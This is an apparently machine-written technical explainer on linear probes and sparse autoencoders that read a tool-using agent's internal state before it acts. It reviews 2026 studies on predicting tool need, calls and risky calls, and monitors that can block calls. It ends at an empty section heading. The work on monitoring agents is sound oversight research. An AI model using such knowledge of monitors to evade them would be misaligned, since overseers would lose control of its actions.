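# Sparse autoencoders and linear probes for reading an agent's internal state before it calls a tool

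## What can be read inside an agent before it calls a tool?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, which are outside functions such as a web search, a database query or an email client. Suppose a user asks an agent for a company's latest balance sheet, and the agent has one tool that searches financial filings and another that sends email. The model receives the request and a description of each tool. It then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it writes a call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. The loop ends when the model answers.

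The decision point is the moment in an agent's loop just before the model either answers or writes a tool call. One session can contain dozens of them, with very different stakes. A needless search wastes a small fee and a few seconds, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. Logs record either mistake only after the tool has run, so researchers have tried to read the model's internal numbers at the decision point. They use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers, and sometimes also sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite the numbers as a few active features that a person can inspect.

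*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) combines sparse autoencoders with linear probes and compares three things at each decision point: what the task requires, what the internal state signals and what the agent does. The balance sheet requires a search because the latest figures are newer than the model's training data, so an agent that recites figures from memory has missed a necessary call. If the user then asks whether the company's debts exceed its cash, another search is unnecessary because the balance sheet is already in the text. Opening the email tool at either step would be a more consequential mistake. In a benchmark with an answer key, anyone can compare the requirement with the behaviour without looking inside the model, but reading the internal signal requires methods such as sparse autoencoders and linear probes.

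### From the prompt to a hidden state

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's prompt contains far more tokens than the user's one-line request. In the prompts that Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, the request appears among role instructions, a formal description of every tool and a template for the format of a call. Their simple coding prompts are several hundred tokens long. Their telecom-support conversations ranged from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools.

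For every token the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, work with vectors of 2,880 numbers for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes an update from the token's own vector and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it on:

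new vector = old vector + the layer's output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its opposite.

The model computes the first token of its output from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which can include information from the whole prompt. In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, a tool call opens with a special marker token. Gong and colleagues point out that, with the model's written reasoning switched off, the choice between calling a tool and answering depends on whether that marker is the most likely first token. The choice therefore follows from a single vector at a known position.

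Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so later text doesn't change a hidden state. Researchers can therefore record hidden states after a response is complete. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, let the models write their full responses, then passed each transcript through the model once more and extracted the hidden states at the positions they wanted. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

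### The linear probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability p:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w has one weight for each entry of h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The number b shifts the total, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

In a toy model whose hidden states have only two entries, a probe for whether a step needs a tool might have w = (1.5, −1.0) and b = −0.5. If the hidden state at the balance-sheet step is (2.0, 0.5), the total is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) is about 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% chance that the step needs a tool. If the state at another step is (0.2, 1.2), the total is 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.4, and the chance is about 20%. The states with a total of zero form a straight line (a hyperplane when there are thousands of entries), and w points across it from the no-tool side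 to the tool side. Because w is a direction in the model's space, researchers can compare it with other directions.

Training finds w and b from labelled examples. With a label y of 1 for "needs a tool" and 0 for "does not", the loss on one example is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

which is small when p lies close to the label. Say the step with p = 0.20 did need a tool after all. The loss there is 1.62. Its slope with respect to w is (p − y)h, or −0.80 × (0.2, 1.2), and a step of size 0.5 against the slope moves w to about (1.58, −0.52) and b to about −0.10. The same hidden state now gets p = 0.40. Training repeats this over all the examples until the average loss stops falling, and the language model stays fixed throughout.

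*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes on image classifiers. It compared them to thermometers that take readings in many places at once. It also noted that training a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

A probe's labels determine what it reads. For a need probe, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had each model attempt every task without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as needing one. The labels for a call probe record whether the model went on to call a tool. For a risk probe, someone has to grade the calls by consequence, with a search near the bottom of the scale and an email near the top. These probes can all use the same hidden state, each with its own weight vector w, and their scores can differ. For example,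 an agent that recites a balance sheet from memory might well have a high need score and a low call score.

Testing on fresh examples is important because a probe with more weights than training examples can separate almost any labelling of them, even a random one. Sun and colleagues join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reproduced their probe with 94,720 inputs and 900 training prompts. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.9998 on those prompts but fell to 0.880 on 2,250 new ones. The usual precautions are a penalty on large weights and strict separation of training and test data. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) use both in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, training on 70% of their examples and testing on the other 30%.

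Even a good score on new prompts is evidence only that the hidden state contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio stress that layers never add information as they process an input, but only rearrange it into a more usable form. Whatever a need probe detects about a request was therefore already in the prompt, and the probe by itself cannot show that the model uses it.

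### The sparse autoencoder

A probe's weights are hard to interpret because a single entry in a model's activations seldom represents just one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

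An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026):

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the model's space. The function φ keeps most of the entries at zero. One common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Another is TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest. Training with ReLU typically minimises

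L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second charges for activity, with α setting the price.

A small example shows the effect of the penalty on feature strengths. Let h = (1, 1), and suppose the SAE has three directions available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild h from the first two at strength 1 each, with a penalty of 2α, or from the diagonal alone at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41α. Both reconstructions are exact, so using the diagonal alone gives the lower loss. If the model's hidden states often lie along the diagonal, the SAE will tend to keep a separate feature for it.

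Bricken and colleagues popularized sparse autoencoders by using one to split the activity of a 512-neuron layer into 4,096 features. They trained it on 8 billion samples of that activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the same method in parallel, and both works treat it as a version of sparse dictionary learning, an older problem.

Nothing in the SAE's training refers to tools, and its features start out unlabeled. A person or, often, another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label, such as "numerical data", as a guess about what those texts have in common. An SAE probe uses the same formula as before with z in place of h, p = σ(w·z + b), while a raw probe works on h directly. The SAE probe's inputs are labeled features that a person can inspect. However, ĥ never matches h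 exactly, and the part that the SAE fails to capture may contain some of the signal.

### Scores, and what a constant guess would get

Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 decision points, 100 of which need a tool. A need probe flags 150 points, 60 of them correctly. It therefore misses 40 points that needed a tool and raises 90 false alarms.

Accuracy is the share of all steps that the probe gets right, here 870 of 1,000. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60 of 150, and recall is the share of tool-needing steps that get a flag, 60 of 100. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 computes F1 separately for each class, the no-tool steps included, and takes the plain average, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table of outcomes:

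MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "tool" and "no tool" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones, in the same order. MCC ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions are uncorrelated with the true labels.

Now compare the probe with a rule that ignores the hidden state and answers "no tool" every time.

| Score | Always "no tool" | The probe |
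|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Precision | undefined (no flags) | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.42 |

The probe is less accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer, although the probe finds 60 of the 100 steps that matter and the rule finds none. The rule's accuracy is called the constant baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it. The skew in the toy case is realistic. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, count a problem as needing a tool if the model gets it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. By this measure, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator on 578 of 4,000 arithmetic problems, so always answering "not needed" would be right 85.5% of the time. They report MCC for this reason, and regard 0.3 to 0.5 as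 moderate to good and anything higher as good to strong.

AUROC instead uses the probe's probabilities directly, without a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two steps that need a tool score 0.9 and 0.6, and three that don't score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The step that needs a tool scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A probe that gives every step the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the mix of classes.

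Because AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of positive and negative cases, it is good for comparing models, but it can make a probe for something rare look more useful than it is. Suppose one call in a hundred is dangerous, and a risk probe catches 90% of the dangerous calls while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. The probe would look good on a balanced test, but in use only about 8% of its alarms would be real. For such cases, Yeats and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores the share of positive cases (0.01 in this example) instead of 0.5.

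### Three moments at which to take the reading

A monitor can read the model's internal state before the model produces any output for the step. Sun and colleagues use the last input token, whereas Tatsat and Shater average over the last 32 tokens. Intervening at this point wastes the least computation, because the model has not yet generated anything for the step. The drawback is that the call does not exist yet. If the agent is about to send an email, the text and perhaps the recipient are still undecided, so a probe can at best detect that the model is leaning towards the email tool.

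Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a probe can also read the model's state after that reasoning but before the call. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate call probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends. Before any reasoning, their best probes already had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark. The score dipped early in the reasoning and was close to perfect at its end. In contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may abstain from acting, found that the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, close to the 0.631 available from the text alone, and then jumped to 0.976 at the end. The tasks differ, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

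The papers agree on the near-perfect score at the end of the reasoning, but it deserves some suspicion. *Why2Speak* warns that a hidden state at that point may hold information copied from the reasoning the model has just written. If the reasoning ends with a plan to search the filings, a probe that predicts a search adds little to what a reader could learn from the text.

The last chance to read the agent's state comes after the model has written the call and before the software runs it. By then the agent has decided to call a tool, but the call may still have the wrong tool, company or recipient. Yeats and colleagues read the hidden state at the call's final token. Healy and colleagues combine the states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket, and feed them to a small two-layer network, which can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot. When the network's score passes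 a threshold, their system can block the call, ask the user to confirm it, switch to a fallback or have the model try again. Checking this late doesn't save the tokens used to write the call, but it can still stop an email from being sent.

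## Can a probe tell whether a tool is needed?

Researchers have labeled the data for need probes in three ways. Sun and colleagues label a question as needing a tool if the model fails it without one, and Cheng and colleagues do so if the model fails at least one of ten such attempts. Tatsat and Shater use recorded agent sessions and label a step as needing a tool if the next recorded action is a tool call. The same question can get different labels under these rules, so a good score doesn't mean quite the same thing for each probe.

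### Three labels for one question

Take 504 × 61, an example from the arithmetic problems of Cheng and colleagues (the answer is 30,744). Suppose that a weak model gets it right in three attempts out of ten and a strong model in nine out of ten. Suppose also that the problem came up in a recorded session, and that the agent there worked out the product without a calculator. The most likely labels are then:

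| Rule | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Next recorded action | not needed | not needed |
| Failure on one attempt without tools | needed | not needed |
| At least one failure in ten attempts | needed | needed |

The recorded action gives both models the same label because it doesn't depend on either of them. It also passes on the recorded agent's habits. If that agent used a calculator to add 20 and 20, the probe learns that such sums need one, even for a model that never gets them wrong. But this is the only one of the three rules that works for sending an email, where there is no answer for the model to get right without the tool.

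If the label depends on a single attempt, a lucky guess can make it wrong. One task in Sun and colleagues' benchmark asks whether 104,729 is prime. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, and when it is, the task gets the label "not needed". Requiring ten correct attempts mostly removes this problem, because ten independent guesses would all be right only about once in a thousand times. But then a single failure gets the task labelled "needed", even if the model usually solves it. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, and a 54% chance in fifteen.

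The number of attempts is therefore part of the definition. When Cheng and colleagues went from five attempts to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, it rose from 22.5% to 31.4%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had a smaller effect.

The choice of model matters more than either setting. Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the 4,000 arithmetic problems, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B needed one for 52% of the same problems. On TruthfulQA, the shares for the four models tested ranged only from 26% to 31%, but the models failed on partly different questions. Using the same label for all models would miss both differences.

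The two failure rules tie the label to the model, but neither checks whether a model that fails on its own would also fail with a tool. All three rules also reduce need to a yes or a no. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead investigates whether hidden states encode the particular capabilities a request calls for.

### From a recorded session to a score

In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used a model's internal state to decide whether to use a tool. Their method, MeCo, prompts the model to say whether it needs a tool and applies a probe to the hidden state at the first word of the reply, which is always "Yes" or "No". To build the probe, they ran the same questions and replies under two opposite instructions, one calling for a good sense of the model's own limits and one for a poor sense of them, and took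 the difference between the two hidden states for each pair. The probe is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Two cut-offs, tuned on separate data, turn the probe's score into a decision.

On Metatool, a set of 1,040 queries with one fixed label each, Llama-3-8B's own yes-or-no answers were right 58.3% of the time, while MeCo's decisions were right 74.0% of the time. A tuned cut-off on the model's probability of answering "Yes", which requires no hidden states, reached 62.7%. MeCo's advantage over the tuned cut-off was smaller with Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, at 74.7% to 73.1%. A longer prompt with examples cut MeCo's gain on Llama-3-8B to about three points.

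MeCo also requires asking the model whether it needs a tool. Cheng and colleagues found that, on 49% of their arithmetic problems, asking Qwen3-8B for a yes-or-no judgment first changed whether it then called a tool. MeCo's score may therefore not describe an agent that works on a task without being asked this question.

Tatsat and Shater read the model's internal state without asking the model any questions. They use NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains records of multi-step agent sessions, called trajectories. They put the steps of each trajectory in order and cut the text at every decision point. Each example contains all the text up to that point and nothing after it, and its label records whether the next action was a tool call.

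They pass each text through GPT-OSS 20B or Google's Gemma 3 27B and take the hidden states at six layers of the first model or four of the second. At each layer they average the states of the last 32 tokens. This average is steadier than a single token's state and still takes little compute while an agent is running. However, it blends the vector from which the model computes its next token with 31 others. It is also an unusual input for SAEs, which normally train on the states of single tokens.

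They use a publicly available SAE for each layer to turn the average into a list of features, then join the lists. They keep the features that best separate the tool steps from the others, 200 for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma, and train a logistic probe on them with a penalty on large weights. For GPT-OSS they use the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and sets many weights to exactly zero. For Gemma they use the elastic net, which also penalizes the squared weights and so tends to spread weight across features that carry similar information.

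On trajectories held back from training, the probes did as follows:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, probe agrees | 760 | 691 |
| Tool needed, probe misses it | 267 | 236 |
| No tool needed, probe agrees | 741 | 610 |
| No tool needed, false alarm | 225 | 284 |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy of always answering "needed" | 51.5% | 50.9% |

The two classes are nearly equal in size, so accuracy is a fair measure, and the probes beat the constant baseline by 24 points for GPT-OSS and 21 for Gemma. The MCC, calculated from the same counts, is 0.51 for GPT-OSS and 0.43 for Gemma. The probes pick up a real signal, but an operator who relied on them would miss about one needed call in four with either model and get false alarms on 23% of the no-tool steps with GPT-OSS and 32% with Gemma. Part of the error comes from the SAE, since probes on the raw hidden states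 did several points better on both models.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. At many steps, a sensible agent could either search or answer from what it has, but only the recorded choice counts as correct.

### One trajectory, step by step

Tatsat and Shater print the GPT-OSS probe's score at all 16 listed steps of trajectory 3344, in which a user asks about one company after another. It is easiest to follow with the steps grouped by request:

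| Request | Score at the first step | Scores at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Suncor: user confirms the ticker and an API key | 0.689 | 0.030 |
| Emerson: income and cash flow | 0.021 | |
| IBM: overview and ratios | 0.060 | |
| Upcoming stock-market listings | 0.846 | 0.252 |
| Healthcare and senior-living companies | 0.923 | |
| Johnson & Johnson: earnings schedule | 0.632 | 0.163, 0.040 |
| Brookdale: balance sheet | 0.548 | 0.129 |
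| The Trade Desk: balance sheet | 0.656 | 0.076 |
| Tesla: income statement | 0.881 | 0.202 |

The score is often high when a request arrives and falls once the tool's results are in the text. For the Tesla request, it drops from 0.881 at the first step to 0.202 at the next, although the conversation is still about Tesla's finances, so the probe is not just detecting financial vocabulary. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags seven of the nine first steps and none of the seven later ones.

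The exceptions are the Emerson and IBM requests, which score 0.021 and 0.060 even though both ask for company figures, much like the Tesla request. Brookdale only narrowly clears the cut-off. The six steps that Tatsat and Shater discuss in their main text include Brookdale but neither Emerson nor IBM, though they present the trajectory as an illustration, not a test.

The paper doesn't give the recorded action for each step, so it's hard to say whether the two low scores are mistakes. The number of steps is one hint, because a request that leads to a call normally takes at least two, one to write the call and another to answer from the result. The Emerson and IBM requests take one step each, so if the listing is complete, the recorded agent may have answered them without a call, and the low scores would be correct. But the healthcare request also takes one step, so by the same reasoning its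 score of 0.923 would be a false alarm.

A simple rule that ignores the model and answers "needed" whenever the user has just made a new request would agree with the probe at 14 of the 16 steps. Judging from this trajectory alone, the probe might be detecting little more than whether the user spoke last.

A second trajectory makes that less likely. The user asks about investing in Bitcoin at regular intervals under different price paths, which requires the agent to calculate. When the user makes the last request, for a table of average prices and totals, the score is 0.303. It is then 0.563, 0.733, 0.570, 0.674 and 0.594 as the work goes on. Over the whole trajectory, the new-request rule agrees with the probe at only 6 of 16 steps. A calculation can take many calls where a lookup takes one, so scores that stay up may well be right, though again there are no recorded actions to confirm it.

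### A benchmark built around need

In recorded sessions nobody controls how badly a step needs a tool. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote a benchmark, When2Tool, in which the need varies by design. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and its own type of question. Fifteen of them pose single-step tasks, five for each of three reasons to use a tool:

- The calculation may be too large. An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies numbers of eleven or twelve digits.
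- The model may not know the fact. An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one for the "coolant class" of an invented organisation, which the model can't have met in training.
- The procedure may be too long to follow without slips. An easy task asks what a one-line program prints, and a hard one asks for the output of a loop that runs 111 times.

The other three environments chain three steps, so each answer feeds into the next question. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The fifteen single-step environments supply 900 tasks for training and 2,250 for testing, and the chained environments add 180 for training and 450 for testing.

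The difficulty levels only roughly indicate whether a task needs a tool, because that depends on the model. Without tools, Qwen3-32B solved 83% of the easy test tasks and 21% of the hard ones. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 37% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, so it needed a tool for most of the easy tasks.

Sun and colleagues trained a need probe for each of six models. These are the results on the 2,250 single-step test tasks:

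| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Constant baseline (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 84.7% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 87.7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 84.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 89.2% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 88.5% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 87.2% | 53% |

The last column comes from the models' success rates without tools, and it is approximate because those rates also cover the chained tasks. For five of the models, the probe beats a constant guess by 28 to 39 points, a much wider margin than on the Nemotron trajectories. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margin is only about eight points. That model fails most tasks without tools, so always guessing "needed" is usually right. The AUROC of 0.894 makes its probe look closer to the others than it would be in use.

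The probes need little training data. With 90 labelled tasks instead of 900, their AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.89. Separate probes for the chained tasks scored from 0.80 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.97 for Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues suggest that the low score reflects noisier labels, because Llama-3.3-70B tends to call too few tools on these tasks. That explanation is hard to follow, since the labels depend only on how the model performs without tools.

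These results are better than those of Tatsat and Shater, but the two experiments differ in their labels, their models, the tokens they read and whether they use an SAE. The tasks also differ in kind. When2Tool consists of short, self-contained questions designed to be either within or beyond a model's abilities, while a long agent session offers few such clear cases.

### Need or mere difficulty?

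By this definition, a task needs a tool if it is too hard for the particular model without one. The probe might be detecting something like the model's own limits, or only signs of difficulty that anyone can see in the prompt, such as a pair of twelve-digit numbers.

The benchmark's difficulty levels alone can't explain the probe's scores. For Qwen3-4B, a rule that answers "needed" for every hard task and "not needed" for the rest would be right about 72% of the time, based on the model's success rates at each level. Ranking tasks by level would give an AUROC of about 0.74. The probe has an accuracy of 87.7% and an AUROC of 0.948. When the test covers only easy, only medium or only hard tasks, the probe's AUROC is still between 0.83 and 0.96 for every model.

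However, the probe could achieve this just by recognizing the type of question. Suppose half of the easy tasks ask for a capital city and half ask for the MD5 hash of a word, a long code that a program computes from the text. If the model fails on 10% of the capitals and 90% of the hashes, a probe that only tells hashes from capitals would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it couldn't tell one hash task from another. The training and test data contain the same fifteen environments, so the probe could rely heavily on such differences between types of question.

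Sun and colleagues ran a more direct check on Qwen3-4B by training a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Its labels were the benchmark's difficulty levels, regardless of whether the model had solved the tasks. They then used each probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response that pushed it towards either answering or calling a tool. At one setting, the model got 84.8% of answers correct with 0.456 calls per task using the need probe, and 82.2% with 0.469 calls using the difficulty probe.

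Labels based on the model's own failures therefore helped, but by less than three points, and that difference may have other causes. The difficulty probe was trained on 600 tasks, compared with 900 for the need probe, and its training data had no medium tasks, although the test included them. At other settings the two probes led to quite different numbers of calls, which makes them hard to compare. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that their probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

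They also compared the probe with three ways of getting a confidence score from the model's output, again on Qwen3-4B and with the same opening sentences. In the first, the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, the score is the probability that its response begins with a tool call. In the third, the model is asked whether it can solve the task without tools, and the score is the probability that it answers no. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe led to 90.4% correct answers, the yes-or-no question to 87.1%, and the tool-call probability to 85.6%. The stated confidence couldn't be set to that level of tool use because too many tasks got the same number. At its nearest useful setting, it led to 82.4% correct answers with 0.519 calls per task, and the probe got more answers right with fewer calls.

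This is decent evidence that the hidden state is a better guide to whether a tool is needed than the model's own statements are. But the probe was trained on 900 labelled tasks, while the confidence scores involved no training, so some of the probe's lead may be due to the training. A classifier trained on the text of the same 900 tasks would be a better baseline, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

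Another useful test would be to swap the labels between models. If a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B predicted the failures of Qwen3-1.7B as well as those of Qwen3-32B, it would be detecting properties of the task. If it predicted Qwen3-32B's failures clearly better, that would suggest it detects something about that model's limits. The experiments so far show that the probe picks up more than the difficulty level, but not that it picks up more than the visible features of a task.

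### Why arithmetic is easier than facts

Results from Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. For the calculator, they used 4,000 arithmetic problems from 13 families, ranging from single sums such as 21 + 59 to products such as 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 one-digit terms. For the search tool, they used factual questions from TruthfulQA. They trained a separate need probe for each layer at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and tested the probes on the held-out 30% of questions.

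On arithmetic, the MCC was above 0.4 across broad stretches of the middle and late layers for most of the models. On TruthfulQA, it was above 0.4 in a much smaller area, near the end of the question and mainly in the two Llama models. The gap remained in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Across all 80 of its layers and the last five tokens, a total of 400 positions, the probes reached 0.4 at 345 positions on arithmetic and 158 on TruthfulQA.

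Their explanation is that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in its text, because a harder expression has longer numbers or more terms. The difficulty of a factual question usually isn't. For example, When2Tool includes questions about the year humans first landed on the Moon and the year the Treaty of Tordesillas was signed. The questions have the same form, but only the second is likely to cause a model trouble.

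If this is right, it also helps explain why the scores on When2Tool are so high. Its hard factual questions are about invented things, such as the "Accord of Velmorath", and an unfamiliar name may be as clear a sign that a tool is needed as a twelve-digit number. The medium tasks have fewer such signs, and the probe's AUROC was lowest on them for all six models.

The gap may have other causes. The TruthfulQA probes were trained on only about 570 questions, while the arithmetic probes had 2,800 problems. Cutting the When2Tool training set from 900 tasks to 225 lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04, so the smaller dataset could account for part of the difference. TruthfulQA also concentrates on questions that many people get wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the wrong answer as readily as a right one, and its hidden state might then contain no sign of the error for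 a probe to detect.

The signal on TruthfulQA is weak, but it is still better than the models' own reports. Cheng and colleagues asked each of their four smaller models whether it needed a tool before letting it answer. On arithmetic, the MCC between these replies and the actual need ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. On TruthfulQA, the two Qwen models scored 0.05 and 0.19, and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse than chance. Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" to all 817 questions, although it had failed at least once on 228 of them.

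## Does the model act on the need that the probe finds, and can the reading correct it?

A model may answer without a tool even when a need probe on its hidden state indicates that it should use one. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models get this decision wrong by letting their four smaller models use the calculator or the search tool on the questions already labelled for each model. They counted a mismatch when a model didn't make a call it needed or made one it didn't need. Depending on the model, mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

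They attribute most of this to a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model's internal state represents the need for a tool but the model does not call one. If they are right, an operator could improve an agent just by making it follow the probe.

### Missed calls and needless calls

The published counts also show how often each model called a tool when it needed one and when it didn't. The last column of this table is calculated from the same counts. A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch on exactly the questions that need a tool.

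| Model and task | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
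| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

Most of the models called tools somewhat more often when they needed them, but Llama-3.2-3B did the reverse on arithmetic. A model's most common error can also depend on the task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 needless calls and missed only 140 needed ones, while on TruthfulQA it missed more needed calls than it made needless ones.

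In seven of the eight cases, a model that never called a tool would have had fewer mismatches than the real one. That doesn't make it a better agent, because the mismatch rate counts needless calls and missed calls equally. Qwen3-8B's needless calculator calls wasted a little time, but without a calculator it would have risked wrong answers on 578 problems. The rate also counts a correct direct answer as an error if the model failed the problem in an earlier attempt. So a method that lowers the mismatch rate has to be compared with the never-call rate in the last column as well as with the model's own behaviour.

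### Near-orthogonal directions

Cheng and colleagues next trained a probe on the same hidden states to predict whether the model would call the tool. Its MCC was at least 0.4 across most layers and token positions in nearly every model. In Llama-3.1-70B it reached that level at 395 of 400 positions on arithmetic and 361 on TruthfulQA, more than the need probe on both tasks. It makes sense that the call is easier to read than the need for it, at least at the last token, because the model computes its choice from that token's hidden state.

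Each probe has a weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how similar their directions are:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the need and call directions were fairly similar in some of the middle layers. In the late layers at the last token, the cosine was close to zero for all the models. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues argue that this explains the mismatch, because the two signals separate where the model picks its next token.

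However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B, and the measured values are only about twice that. The probes therefore found hardly any alignment, but this does not show that the model keeps need and action apart in any special way. The result still counts against the simplest account of tool use, in which the model calls a tool whenever its need signal is high, because the two directions should then be similar. The higher values in the middle layers show that the method can detect alignment where it exists.

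Low alignment between the two probes may also only reflect the mismatch between need and action. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the MCC between need and action is only 0.22, based on the published counts, and there is little reason to expect two probes trained on such weakly related labels to point the same way. This can't explain why alignment falls between the middle and late layers, because the labels are the same at every layer. But the model has finished its computation by the last layer, so it may have used the need signal earlier, with some of that signal still present at the end.

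A more basic problem is that a probe's weights don't have to match the direction the model uses. Suppose two entries of the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. A need probe that reads only the first entry has weights (1, 0), and a call probe that reads only the second has weights (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is zero, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The training data may also be too limited to determine the weights. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have more entries than either task had training questions, so many weight vectors would fit the labels equally well.

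There is causal evidence for the call direction. Cheng and colleagues added it to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, or subtracted it, on questions where the model had taken the wrong action. After they tried several strengths, this corrected at least 94.5% of the decisions in seven of eight settings, and 66.2% in the eighth, where Qwen3-8B had failed to search. They describe their evidence for the need direction as correlational. They didn't run the same test on it, arguing that no output directly shows what the model takes the need to be. But adding the need direction and counting the calls would test fairly directly whether the model uses it.

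### Tracing the errors

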